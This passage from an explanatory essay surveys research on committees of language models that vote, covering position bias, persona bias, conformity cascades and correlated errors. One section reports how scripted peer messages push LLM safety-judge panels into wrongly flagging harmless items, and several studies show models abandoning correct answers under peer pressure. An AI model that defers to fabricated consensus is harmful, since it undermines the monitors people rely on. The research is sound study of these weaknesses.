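Personas also caused a new error. The students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and in their favourite category, but GPT-4 with a persona gave such projects a larger share. Yang and colleagues think the students also considered what was good for others. A simpler explanation is that people have many interests that a short survey doesn't record, and the model had only the survey. Either way, this bias would be a serious flaw in an agent voting on a real person's behalf.

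Raising the temperature made the ballots more varied, but not more like the students' ballots. Increasing it from 1 to 1.5 raised the average difference between two GPT-4 ballots from 0.44 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the τ with the students' ranking fell only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37. At a temperature of 2, the ballots were about as varied as the students' but predicted their choices less well. Temperature adds randomness to every ballot, whereas much of the variety among people comes from stable differences in what they want. A student who depends on night buses, for example, will probably vote for them every time.

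### Position bias in newer models

Later studies measure position bias more directly by moving the correct answer or shuffling the options for every vote. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used about 14,000 four-option exam questions. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, at C and at D. An unbiased model would score the same each time, so the gap between a model's best and worst scores measures its bias. The table gives this gap in percentage points for six of the eight models tested.

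| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Widest gap in four other languages, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the trend has exceptions. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Reasoning helped more reliably than size, narrowing the gap for six of the eight models. DeepSeek's models were almost unaffected by position in their "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. A committee prompt that allows only a ballot therefore removes one of the best protections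 against position bias.

Examples in the prompt can make the bias worse. When the researchers added five sample questions with answers, DeepSeek-V3.2's gap in direct answering rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points. A sample ballot in a voting prompt might have a similar effect.

Exam questions resemble judgment votes. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) is closer to a preference vote because its dilemmas have no correct answer. It gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten pieces of advice that reflected the values of different world regions. It rotated the options so that each kind of advice appeared equally often in each position.

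Rahman and Salam found an effect of list position that is small but too large to ignore in a vote. When models chose the East European advice, it was listed first 15.5 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Rahman and Salam call the effect negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.05 and 0.09. But their analysis pools all 17 models, so opposite biases could cancel out.

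Models can have opposite position biases. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models choose among eight products in two rows of four. All three models in the main test preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. They estimate that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 37 percent of the time if all eight were identical, compared with 13 percent for Gemini and 11 percent for Claude. An unbiased model would choose it 12.5 percent of the time.

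The biases persisted when the models received a plain list of data instead of a picture of the page, and telling the models to ignore position did not significantly reduce them. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a bias measured in one version may not hold in the next.

Other tests found smaller effects. In *PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models judged which of two arguments had changed somebody's mind. Twelve picked the first argument 45 to 58 percent of the time, mostly within the margin of error for 200 pairs. Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the second 60 to 65.5 percent of the time. When model judges ranked five responses in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the response in each position won 17.9 to 22.4 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected if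 position had no effect.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models choose four songs from 48 randomly ordered titles. Most models spread their choices almost evenly over the list. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, two of the weaker models, modestly favoured early titles. People in an older experiment with a similar list favoured the top more than most of the models did. If a list is sorted by popularity, though, even a small preference for early entries helps the options that are already ahead.

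Very long lists can produce much stronger order effects. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5 to 640 options with one correct answer. On a medical diagnosis task with 160 options, three open models picked from the first fifth of the list 46 to 81 percent of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same task fell from 98.5 percent with five options to 77.5 percent with 160 and 49 percent with 640. This drop shows that long lists are hard even for a much stronger model, but it doesn't show that the model's errors favour early options.

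### Close choices are the most vulnerable

Position has more influence when little else separates the options. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models, including GPT-4o, recommend one of two similar products. The models chose the first product 56.3 percent of the time overall, and about 65 percent when the other signals were weak.

The formula that converts a model's scores into probabilities suggests why. Suppose a vote depends on the difference between two options' scores, the temperature is 1, and coming first adds 0.6 to an option's score:

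| Option's lead before the bonus | Votes when it comes first | Votes when it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 35% |
| 1 | 83% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The same bonus moves 30 percent of the votes when the options are level and less than 1 percent when one is far ahead. At temperature zero, the first option gets every vote if the lead is below 0.6, and the order makes no difference if the lead is above 0.6.

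This simplified model fits several of the findings. In CCD-Bench, the Nordic-style advice, which models chose most often, was the least sensitive to position, while the rarely chosen East European advice was the most sensitive. In *FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of a US presidential election, swapping the two candidates in the reply template was enough to flip the votes of simulated swing voters, so experimenters need to vary the order there as well as in the list of options.

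### Letters and numbers

A model may favour an option because of its label rather than its position in the list. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving the early options high numbers and the late ones low numbers. The models still favoured the early options, so order mattered more than the numbers. GPT-4's reaction to reversed project numbers in the Zurich vote suggests that this doesn't hold for every model and task.

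*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models write multiple-choice questions, the letter they favor for the correct answer varies by model family. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to use B, Gemini models used B and C, and nearly all models underused D. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answer appeared in first place more often. Writing questions is a different task from voting, but the result suggests that removing labels from a ballot may not remove the bias.

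An experiment with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, points the other way but is hard to interpret. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, found that removing the letters spread the model's choices more evenly across the four positions, and that shuffling the options spread them more evenly still. Doing both had the strongest effect, but accuracy fell from 67.6 to 23.8 percent, about the level of random guessing. Jeong and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of shortcuts. I think a scoring fault is more likely, because accuracy stayed around 65 percent or higher when they made only one of the changes. Without letters or a fixed order, a scoring program could easily match an answer to the wrong option.

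The safest approach is to shuffle the options on each ballot and then number them from the top. If each option keeps its old number after the shuffle, any preference for a number will favor the same option every time.

### How list order can change the winner

Suppose 55 percent of voters truly prefer B to A, but a fifth of the ballots go to whichever option comes first, regardless of what the voter prefers. If A comes first on every ballot, A gets that fifth plus 45 percent of the rest:

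$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.45 = 0.56$$

A wins with 56 percent. If each ballot has a random order, the biased fifth splits evenly, and B gets

$$0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.55 = 0.54$$

B wins, but by a smaller margin than its true support would give it. If A always comes first, a much smaller bias would elect A, because B loses its majority once more than one ballot in eleven follows the list order instead of the voter's preference.

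It also matters whether each voter gets a separate random order or all of them share one. The table shows how often B would win if every ballot were an independent draw:

| Order on the ballots | 5 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A first for everyone | 39% | almost never |
| One random order shared by everyone | 57% | 50% |
| A separate random order for each voter | 57% | 99% |
| No position bias | 59% | over 99% |

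If all voters see the options in the same random order, the result of a large election is random too, because whichever option comes first wins. Giving each voter a separate random order lets the biases cancel out. With only five voters, it hardly matters whether they share an order, because chance already has so much influence on the result.

### Remedies and their cost

Giving each voter a separate random order requires no extra model calls, so there is little reason not to do it. A small committee can still get an unbalanced set of orders by chance. The designer can prevent this by rotating the options so that each appears equally often in each position. Four options have 24 possible orders, but the four rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC are enough for balance. Five voters can't be divided evenly among four orders, so each would need to vote once with every order, which takes 20 calls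 instead of 5.

Balancing the order of options corrects the totals but can hide how individual voters choose. Buecheler and colleagues point out that a model that always picks the first of two options will look indifferent under a balanced design, because each option gets 50 percent of the votes. Experimenters should therefore report how often each position wins as well as how often each option wins.

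Another approach is to ask the same model several times with different orders and combine its answers. Jeong and colleagues tested a majority vote over ten shuffles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The number of questions the model answered correctly in all five repeats rose from 337 to 389 out of 500, but the vote took ten times as many calls.

Lin and colleagues collected the winners from several shuffled lists and had the model choose among them. With 160 options, accuracy rose from 57.5 to 76.5 percent, using an average of 5.76 calls per question. However, they also report 54.4 percent for what appears to be the same test, repeated with five different sets of shuffles. The figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

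Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, compared remedies for ranked lists. Three small open models ranked films or books for a user, and the researchers presented each list in 20 random orders. They then calculated the average τ between the resulting rankings for lists of 25 items:

| Method | Model runs per ranking | Average τ |
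|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 1 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Borda count over shuffled lists | 3 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Choose the best item, remove it, reshuffle and repeat | 25 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Statistical correction for position | up to 10, plus calibration | 0.06–0.12 |

The researchers also measured exposure, meaning how often an item from each position in the input reached the top five. In a test with films, Llama-3.2-3B favoured items later in the list. The statistical correction made exposure much more even, but the corrected rankings from different input orders were almost unrelated.

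A method can give every list position equal exposure and still produce inconsistent rankings, because exposure is an average over many lists. A program that ranked films at random would do this, since its rankings would agree only by chance. The statistical correction did better than random ranking, putting a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method. But it used only the model's top choice from each run, which probably left the order of the other items close to arbitrary.

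In a plurality vote with hundreds of ballots, balancing the list order across ballots may be enough, because errors in individual ballots largely cancel out. A committee of five that submits full rankings has far fewer ballots to average over, and under a Borda count, errors in the lower places also affect the scores. It therefore gains more from combining several rankings from each model, each made from a reshuffled list, although three rankings per model would triple the number of calls.

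## What changes when models see each other's votes

Shuffling the options lets the errors in separate ballots cancel out. Once models can see earlier votes, their ballots are no longer independent, and many later votes can repeat one early mistake. But a model that copies two earlier votes may be more likely to be right than one that relies on its own answer.

### When copying is reasonable

Suppose several models vote in turn on whether A or B is the correct answer. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each model forms a private opinion that is right with probability $p = 0.7$, independently of the others. A model for which the evidence is evenly balanced votes for its own opinion. The first two models vote for A, and the third privately favours B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives these odds in favour of A:

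$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 \times \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The third model's own opinion against A cancels out one of the two votes for A, leaving one. A still has a 70 percent chance of being right, so the model is more likely to be right if it copies the others.

The third model would have voted for A whichever option it privately favoured, so its vote reveals nothing about its opinion. The fourth model therefore faces the same choice as the third, and every later model also votes for A. Economists call this an information cascade, a term from a 1992 paper by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Every model has acted sensibly, but the result depends on the opinions of the first two.

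In this example, a cascade starts as soon as one answer leads by two votes. The probability that it settles on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

or about 16 percent. Adding voters doesn't help. If 11 models vote separately, the majority is right 92 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent if they vote in turn. With 101 models, a majority of separate votes is almost never wrong, while voting in turn still gives the right answer only 84 percent of the time.

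A model can also follow others for reasons unrelated to evidence. It may defer to a majority even when its own information is better, or vote for the likely winner just to be on the winning side. Voting for the likely winner in this way can also happen in a preference vote, where other voters' choices are usually weak evidence of the voter's own preferences. Both behaviors differ from voting strategically for a compromise candidate, which makes sense only if the vote can change the result.

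To tell these motives apart, an experimenter has to control how reliable the votes are. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which an agent receives a private clue of stated accuracy and then sees the decisions of one to three advisers. In one task, the clue and the advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, so two advisers who agree should outweigh a contrary clue. If the clue were 90 percent accurate, the agent should trust it over the same two advisers, and following them would be deference. Most of the experiments below don't state how reliable the other voters are, so they usually can't show whether models are moving too far toward the other votes, only how far they move.

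### Voting before and after reading the reports

In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had agents vote on what had gone wrong in their joint work. In the largest test, twelve agents played the staff of an investment firm, and the researchers planted a fault in one of them. Agents could vote for any number of the system's 15 components, or none, and the component with the most support was the group's answer.

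Each agent first wrote a report on its own conduct and that of the other agents. In one condition it then voted immediately, while in the other it first read a summary of all the reports, including a list of the components that several agents had flagged. The table compares the results of the two conditions over the same 102 sessions for each model.

| Model | Unanimous cases | Individual votes exactly correct | Group decisions correct |
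|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% → 55% | 35% → 9% | 85% → 36% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% → 43% | 41% → 12% | 83% → 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4% → 30% | 31% → 35% | 67% → 54% |

The groups that voted separately did much better than their members because many agents left their ballots blank, and a blank ballot doesn't count against the right answer.

In the trading sessions, a data feed supplied financial results from the future. This was harmless, but most reports mentioned it. Agents that voted without reading the other reports usually named the real fault. After reading them, many agents kept the real fault on their ballot but added the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used the feed. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82 percent of votes kept the real fault but added a component that was not at fault. The analyst then had at least as much support as the real fault. For the two models with the largest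 drops in accuracy, sharing the reports turned about half of the group decisions from right to wrong and corrected none.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that this differs from a classical cascade, in which voters abandon their own opinion. These agents kept theirs but hedged by adding other names, which was easy because the ballot, like an approval ballot, allowed more than one. A one-name ballot would have forced each agent to choose, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether that would protect the group or make agents drop the right answer.

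The trading case is probably close to a worst case, because almost every voter could see the same conspicuous distraction. The researchers ran the same comparison on a simulated rehabilitation clinic and on a public collection of failed agent tasks. Unanimity rose there too, but the changes in group accuracy were small and could have been due to chance. On the public collection, the share of GPT-OSS 120B's votes that were exactly correct rose from 20 to 36 percent, but the group's accuracy rose only from 48 to 50 percent. Reading the reports made the average voter more accurate but also made the voters more alike, and the second effect nearly cancelled the first.

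In another condition, agents could question each other before voting. In the trading sessions, this brought DeepSeek's group accuracy back up to 67 percent and GPT-OSS 120B's to 48 percent, both still well below their accuracy when voting separately. The questioning also used four to six times as many tokens.

### A safety panel and six scripted peers

The agents in that experiment read real reports, most of which were partly right. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested what happens when a model's peers are all wrong. Six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters each judged whether items such as user questions were unsafe, first alone and then after reading a message from six scripted peers. The peers either all gave the wrong answer or all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models voted to flag it.

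| Vote on harmless items | False alarms, average model | False alarms, panel |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Again, after six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Again, after six peers call the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

With misleading peers, the panel was wrong in all 1,483 of its decisions on harmless items, although the models' individual false-alarm rates averaged 87.5 percent. The panel can be wrong more often than its average member because four false alarms are enough to decide the vote. If five models always raised a false alarm and the sixth did so a quarter of the time, the average would still be 87.5 percent, but the sixth could never change the outcome. Hu and Qu calculated how often the panel would be wrong if the models erred independently at their new, higher rates, and the prediction was also 100 percent. The misleading message's effect on individual votes was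 therefore enough to explain the panel's errors.

When peers only abstained, the average model's false alarms still rose by 20 percentage points. That part of the overall increase comes from being asked again, or from seeing an odd message in which peers offer no comment. Only the remaining 31 points come from the peers' wrong answer.

When peers disagreed with a model's verdict, the model switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3 percent of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 16.8 percent of the time. A model that treated its peers' votes purely as evidence would switch at more similar rates. These models may have been voting as if missing a danger were worse than raising a false alarm. The gap is only a rough measure because the two rates come from different mixtures of models and items, but it explains why the panel missed only slightly more harmful items than before the models saw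 each other's votes, 7.7 percent compared with 6.3.

Agreement among six peers would be strong evidence if the peers were real and had judged separately, so a model that defers to them isn't obviously being unreasonable. The practical risk is that a shared message can appear to contain six independent opinions when it contains one or none.

Newer models vary a lot in how well they resist wrong peers. In a smaller test on about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets, wrong peers overturned 78 to 95 percent of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, 8 to 20 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's and 12 to 58 percent of GPT-5.4 mini's. GPT-5.4 mini, the newest of the three, was not the most resistant. Telling a model afterwards to think independently is a weak remedy. It restored 44 percent of the changed verdicts in the one model that Hu and Qu could test properly.

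### Numbers, reasons and order

Models are generally influenced more as the number of peers grows, with no sharp jump when those peers become a majority. In Hu and Qu's panel, one wrong peer raised the share of correct verdicts that models abandoned by about 12 percentage points, and six raised it to 96 percent. The share of peers who agree doesn't predict the response by itself. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share the post almost never shared it, while one that saw 20 of 100 do so shared it far more often.

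In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) examined what else affects whether a model changes its answer, using GPT-4o mini. A single peer changed the model's answer 48 percent of the time when it gave the model's own second choice, and 29 percent of the time when it gave the answer the model thought least likely. The researchers describe this difference as a response to the peer's "perceived confidence", but they measured the probability that the model itself gave to the peer's answer, which is closer to how plausible it found that answer. The model was also more likely to change its answer when it was unsure of its first one.

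On factual questions, showing the model its peers' reasons as well as their votes raised the rate of changed answers from about 22 to 30 percent. On questions of opinion, reasons made little difference. Reasons also weakened the effect of the balance between agreeing and disagreeing peers, which then hardly predicted whether the model would change its answer. The model followed others more when it read the disagreeing answers first, although the information was the same. Instructions to be "stubborn" or "agreeable" had almost no effect on factual questions.

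Cho and colleagues then had five copies of the model answer 500 difficult exam questions and revise their answers after seeing the others'. In the strong-influence version, peers were described as having graduate degrees and gave reasons for their answers, and disagreeing answers came first. The weak-influence version gave peers high school diplomas, left out their reasons, and put agreeing answers first. The researchers counted the group as correct only if all five agents gave the right answer. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

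| Condition | All five agree | All five are right | Share of unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate short answers | 13% | 4% | about 30% |
| Separate answers with written reasoning | 28% | 23% | about 80% |
| Revised, weak influence | 69% | 16% | about 23% |
| Revised, strong influence | 54% | 29% | about 54% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the right amount of herding can improve a group. The strong-influence groups had the highest accuracy, but their agents were also the only ones that read each other's reasons, and good reasons may have helped more than the pressure to agree. Agents that reasoned separately were nearly as accurate. When they all agreed, they were right about 80 percent of the time, partly because the questions they agreed on were probably easier. Agreement after discussion was a much weaker sign of a correct answer.

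### Who can see whom

In a large group, each model may see only some of the others. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven models judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In the sparsest network, a ring, each model saw two neighbours. In the densest, it saw all six others. After every round, a formula combined the model's verdict with those of its neighbours:

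$$s_i = \frac{\alpha\, p_i y_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", $p$ is each model's stated confidence, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the model's own verdict. The new verdict is "false" if $s_i$ is at least 0.5.

A single GPT-4o was right 70 percent of the time. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the setting that usually worked best, groups of GPT-4o were right 79 percent of the time in the ring and 85 percent when every agent saw all the others. The fully connected groups also reached agreement sooner, after an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1.

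Much of the improvement seems to come from the formula. When the models read their neighbours' reports and decided without it, accuracy was 71 percent in the ring and 76 percent in the densest network. Some of that accuracy could come from pooling seven answers, which a plain majority vote would also do, so the gain from discussion itself may be even smaller.

The formula also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the network. If all models are equally confident, a model's own verdict has 60 percent of the weight when it has two neighbours but only 33 percent when it has six, so six neighbours can overturn it and two can't. Denser groups in this experiment were therefore more conformist by design as well as better connected. They also made more high-confidence errors, especially when the models gave little weight to their own verdicts. A designer who treats stated confidence or quick agreement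 as a sign of accuracy would miss these errors.

### Group size and the direction of a bias

A group can settle on an option that its members don't prefer when asked separately. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a coordination game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To run very large groups, the researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents.

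Some groups of 24 agents strengthened a preference that single agents already had. Others developed a preference where single agents were neutral, and a few settled on the word that single agents favoured less. For example, Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" when it had no history, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

The size of the group changed the odds considerably. Single GPT-4o agents showed no preference between "White" and "African". Groups of them settled on "African" with these frequencies:

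| Agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

An agent's first choice shows its preference before it interacts with other agents. Its later choices depend on how it reacts to what it has seen, and a model can react more strongly to one word than to the other. Luck in the first few encounters often decides the outcome in a small group, whereas in a large group the luck averages out and the uneven reaction leads the group to the same word every time. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

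This game rewards agents for matching, so following the others is the right strategy, and it has no ballot or tally. The results may therefore not carry over to an ordinary committee vote. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a test of one model, or of a committee of five, predicts what a hundred copies will do after several rounds of interaction.

### Popularity counts and runaway cascades

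The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, which also tested for position bias, is closer to voting in turn. After picking four titles, each agent read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each of the 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents did this without seeing other agents' choices, and sixteen groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. The counts started at zero in every group, so differences between groups of the same model show how much early choices matter.

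When agents could see the counts, their recommendations diverged from the same model's independent choices, and different songs became popular in different groups. The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's final success better than its appeal in the independent group did. By the study's measure of divergence, the models moved four to nine times as far from independent choices as people had in an earlier experiment with music downloads.

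In half of the groups that saw counts, the titles were sorted by popularity, so position bias could have helped the leading songs. The other half saw the counts next to titles in random order, and all 13 models still diverged from their independent choices, so position bias can't explain the whole effect. Sorting the list increased the divergence in 12 of the 13 models, for reasons that are less clear. Most of the models had little position bias, but a high place in a visibly sorted list may act as another sign of popularity.

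Cascades among people tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16 human groups, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. Among the models, the match improved in some groups and worsened in others, and the average change was near zero when the lists were sorted. The comparison with people is loose, because people listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the models read lyrics and had to pick four.

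More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 herded about as much as people did when the lists were sorted. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the opposite tendency in systems where agents assess an application one after another. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent of errors, which the paper attributes to cascades. But similar models often agree without any contact, so even agreement this high doesn't show that the later agents copied the first. The song experiment provides stronger evidence on capability because it compared each model's choices with those it made independently.

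### Groups of people and models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents running on a Qwen model into the same groups. Twenty-four participants spent 40 rounds describing an abstract shape. In each round they worked in random pairs, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of final descriptions.

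| Agents among the 24 | Agreement | Pairs made up of a person and an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 8 | 0.53 | 46% |
| 12 | 0.59 | 52% |
| 18 | 0.73 | 39% |

A few agents helped the people agree, but a larger minority of agents made agreement harder. When agents were a large majority, groups agreed again, but on the kind of description the agents preferred. Groups led by people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", whereas groups with 18 agents listed triangles and squares. People in the 18-agent groups were also less satisfied with the final description, even though they had moved towards it.

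The last column, which follows from the group sizes, suggests a partial explanation for the dip in the middle. If people and agents each kept their own style, the average would be lowest where mixed pairs are most common, even if nobody became less willing to adapt. But mixed pairs are most common with 12 agents and the dip is deepest with 8, so this can't fully explain it. The groups were also few and small, and the one with 18 agents had only six people.

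When AI agents made up a low or medium proportion of the group, people were less willing to adopt a description if they believed it came from an AI. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents. A mixed committee that wants its human members' own views should therefore collect them before the agents speak, particularly if the agents are in the majority.

### When discussion helps

A discussion improves the average voter only if it corrects more errors than it causes. Let $a$ be the share of voters who are right beforehand, $c$ the share of wrong voters whom the discussion corrects, and $h$ the share of right voters whom it misleads. Accuracy rises if

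$$(1-a)\,c > a\,h$$

If 80 percent of voters are right at the start, discussion raises that share only if it corrects wrong voters at more than four times the rate at which it misleads right ones. If only 40 percent are right, discussion can help even when it misleads voters at a somewhat higher rate than it corrects them. Discussion can therefore help most on hard questions, provided that some voter has the answer or can recognise a good argument for it.

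Hashemi and colleagues recount a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu, which found that wrong peers misled models more than right peers corrected them. They also report that Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models and found that methods that helped a model resist wrong peers generally made it less receptive to right ones. Written reasoning improved both resistance and receptiveness on questions whose answers a model could work out, but the trade-off remained on harder science questions and simple questions of fact.

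Discussion is thus most useful on questions where voters can check what they hear. A model that has made an arithmetic mistake can verify a correction without trusting the majority. Agents that hold different information may also have to share it before any of them can find the answer. In the trading sessions, by contrast, no agent could easily verify which oddity had caused the failure, and the shared summary mainly drew attention to the most conspicuous one.

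Models should vote before they see anything from each other when they can't check each other's claims, when one misleading message could reach all of them, or when they would otherwise vote in an arbitrary order. A running tally is especially risky because it can favour whichever answer gets the first vote. Models should also reason before they see anything from the others. In the trading sessions, writing a private report before voting raised the group accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B from 37 to 67 percent without any exchange between agents.

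Models can vote before a discussion and again afterwards. If the designer keeps both sets of ballots, they can use the changes to tell whether the discussion brought out a new, checkable reason or merely moved everybody towards the early leader. Hu and Qu suggest giving less weight to votes that change sharply after the models see shared material. Nobody has yet tested that rule, and it would penalise a model for accepting a good correction.

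## Why shared errors make a committee of models weaker than its size suggests

Models that vote without seeing each other's answers can still make the same mistakes. Those that learned from similar text may share a misconception, and a misleading question may fool all of them. A majority vote corrects an error only when most voters don't make it. The value of a committee therefore depends heavily on error correlation, the degree to which its members are wrong on the same cases.

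### The jury theorem

The usual argument for committees comes from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number of voters, $n$, choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and their errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. The majority is then right with probability

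$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. With nine voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. With 25, it is right 98 percent of the time.

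The assumption that all members are equally able can be relaxed. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, recounts a 1989 result that large groups still approach certainty when their members differ in ability, as long as their average accuracy is above one half. The assumption that members' errors are independent is much harder to give up, and it is the one that language models violate most clearly.

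### What nine correlated votes are worth

Let $X_i$ be 1 if voter $i$ is wrong on a question and 0 if it is right. If every voter has the error rate $e$, each $X_i$ has a variance of $e(1-e)$. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors of two voters, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. The share of wrong votes on a question, $\bar X$, then has the variance

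$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{e(1-e)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With $m$ independent voters, the variance would be $e(1-e)/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine voters with an average correlation $\rho$ of 0.44 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, independent voters. This effective number approaches $1/\rho$ as the committee grows, so at that correlation it never exceeds 2.3.

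The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers and so add less information than their number suggests. It is a good measure of redundancy but a poor predictor of accuracy, because it describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, and a majority vote depends only on whether that share exceeds one half. Two committees can have the same effective number and very different results. Suppose that each has nine members who are right 70 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.44:

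- In one committee, all nine members give the same answer on 44 percent of the questions, as if they had consulted one adviser who is right 70 percent of the time. On the other questions they vote independently. The majority is right 81 percent of the time.
- In the other committee, all nine members are right on the easier half of the questions (51 percent). On the rest, each is right only 39 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right 63 percent of the time, which is worse than a single member.

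The second committee does badly because voting magnifies whatever most members tend to do. On a question that most of them get wrong, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

The effective number also doesn't reflect which wrong answers the voters choose. With four options, the right answer can win with a minority of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered over the other three, but it needs a majority if they all go to one option.

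### Why the error doesn't vanish

A simple model of shared errors, the one-factor model, shows what happens as a committee grows. On each question, voter $i$ has a hidden score

$$Z_i = \sqrt{r}\,W + \sqrt{1-r}\,\varepsilon_i$$

and is right if the score is below a cutoff $c$. The common factor $W$ is the same for every voter and stands for whatever makes the question misleading to all of them. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is particular to one voter. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and the cutoff is $c = \Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that each voter is right with probability $p$. The number $r$ is called the latent correlation, since it describes the hidden scores. It is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.

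In a very large committee the individual terms average out, but $W$ does not, because every voter has the same one. Once $W$ is fixed, each voter is right with the same probability, and this probability is above one half only if $\sqrt{r}\,W$ is below $c$. The majority is almost certainly right on those questions and almost certainly wrong on the others. Its error rate therefore approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{c}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

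which is above zero whenever $r$ is. For voters who are right 70 percent of the time, an error correlation of 0.44 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.66. One voter is then wrong 30 percent of the time, nine voters about 27 percent and an unlimited number 26 percent.

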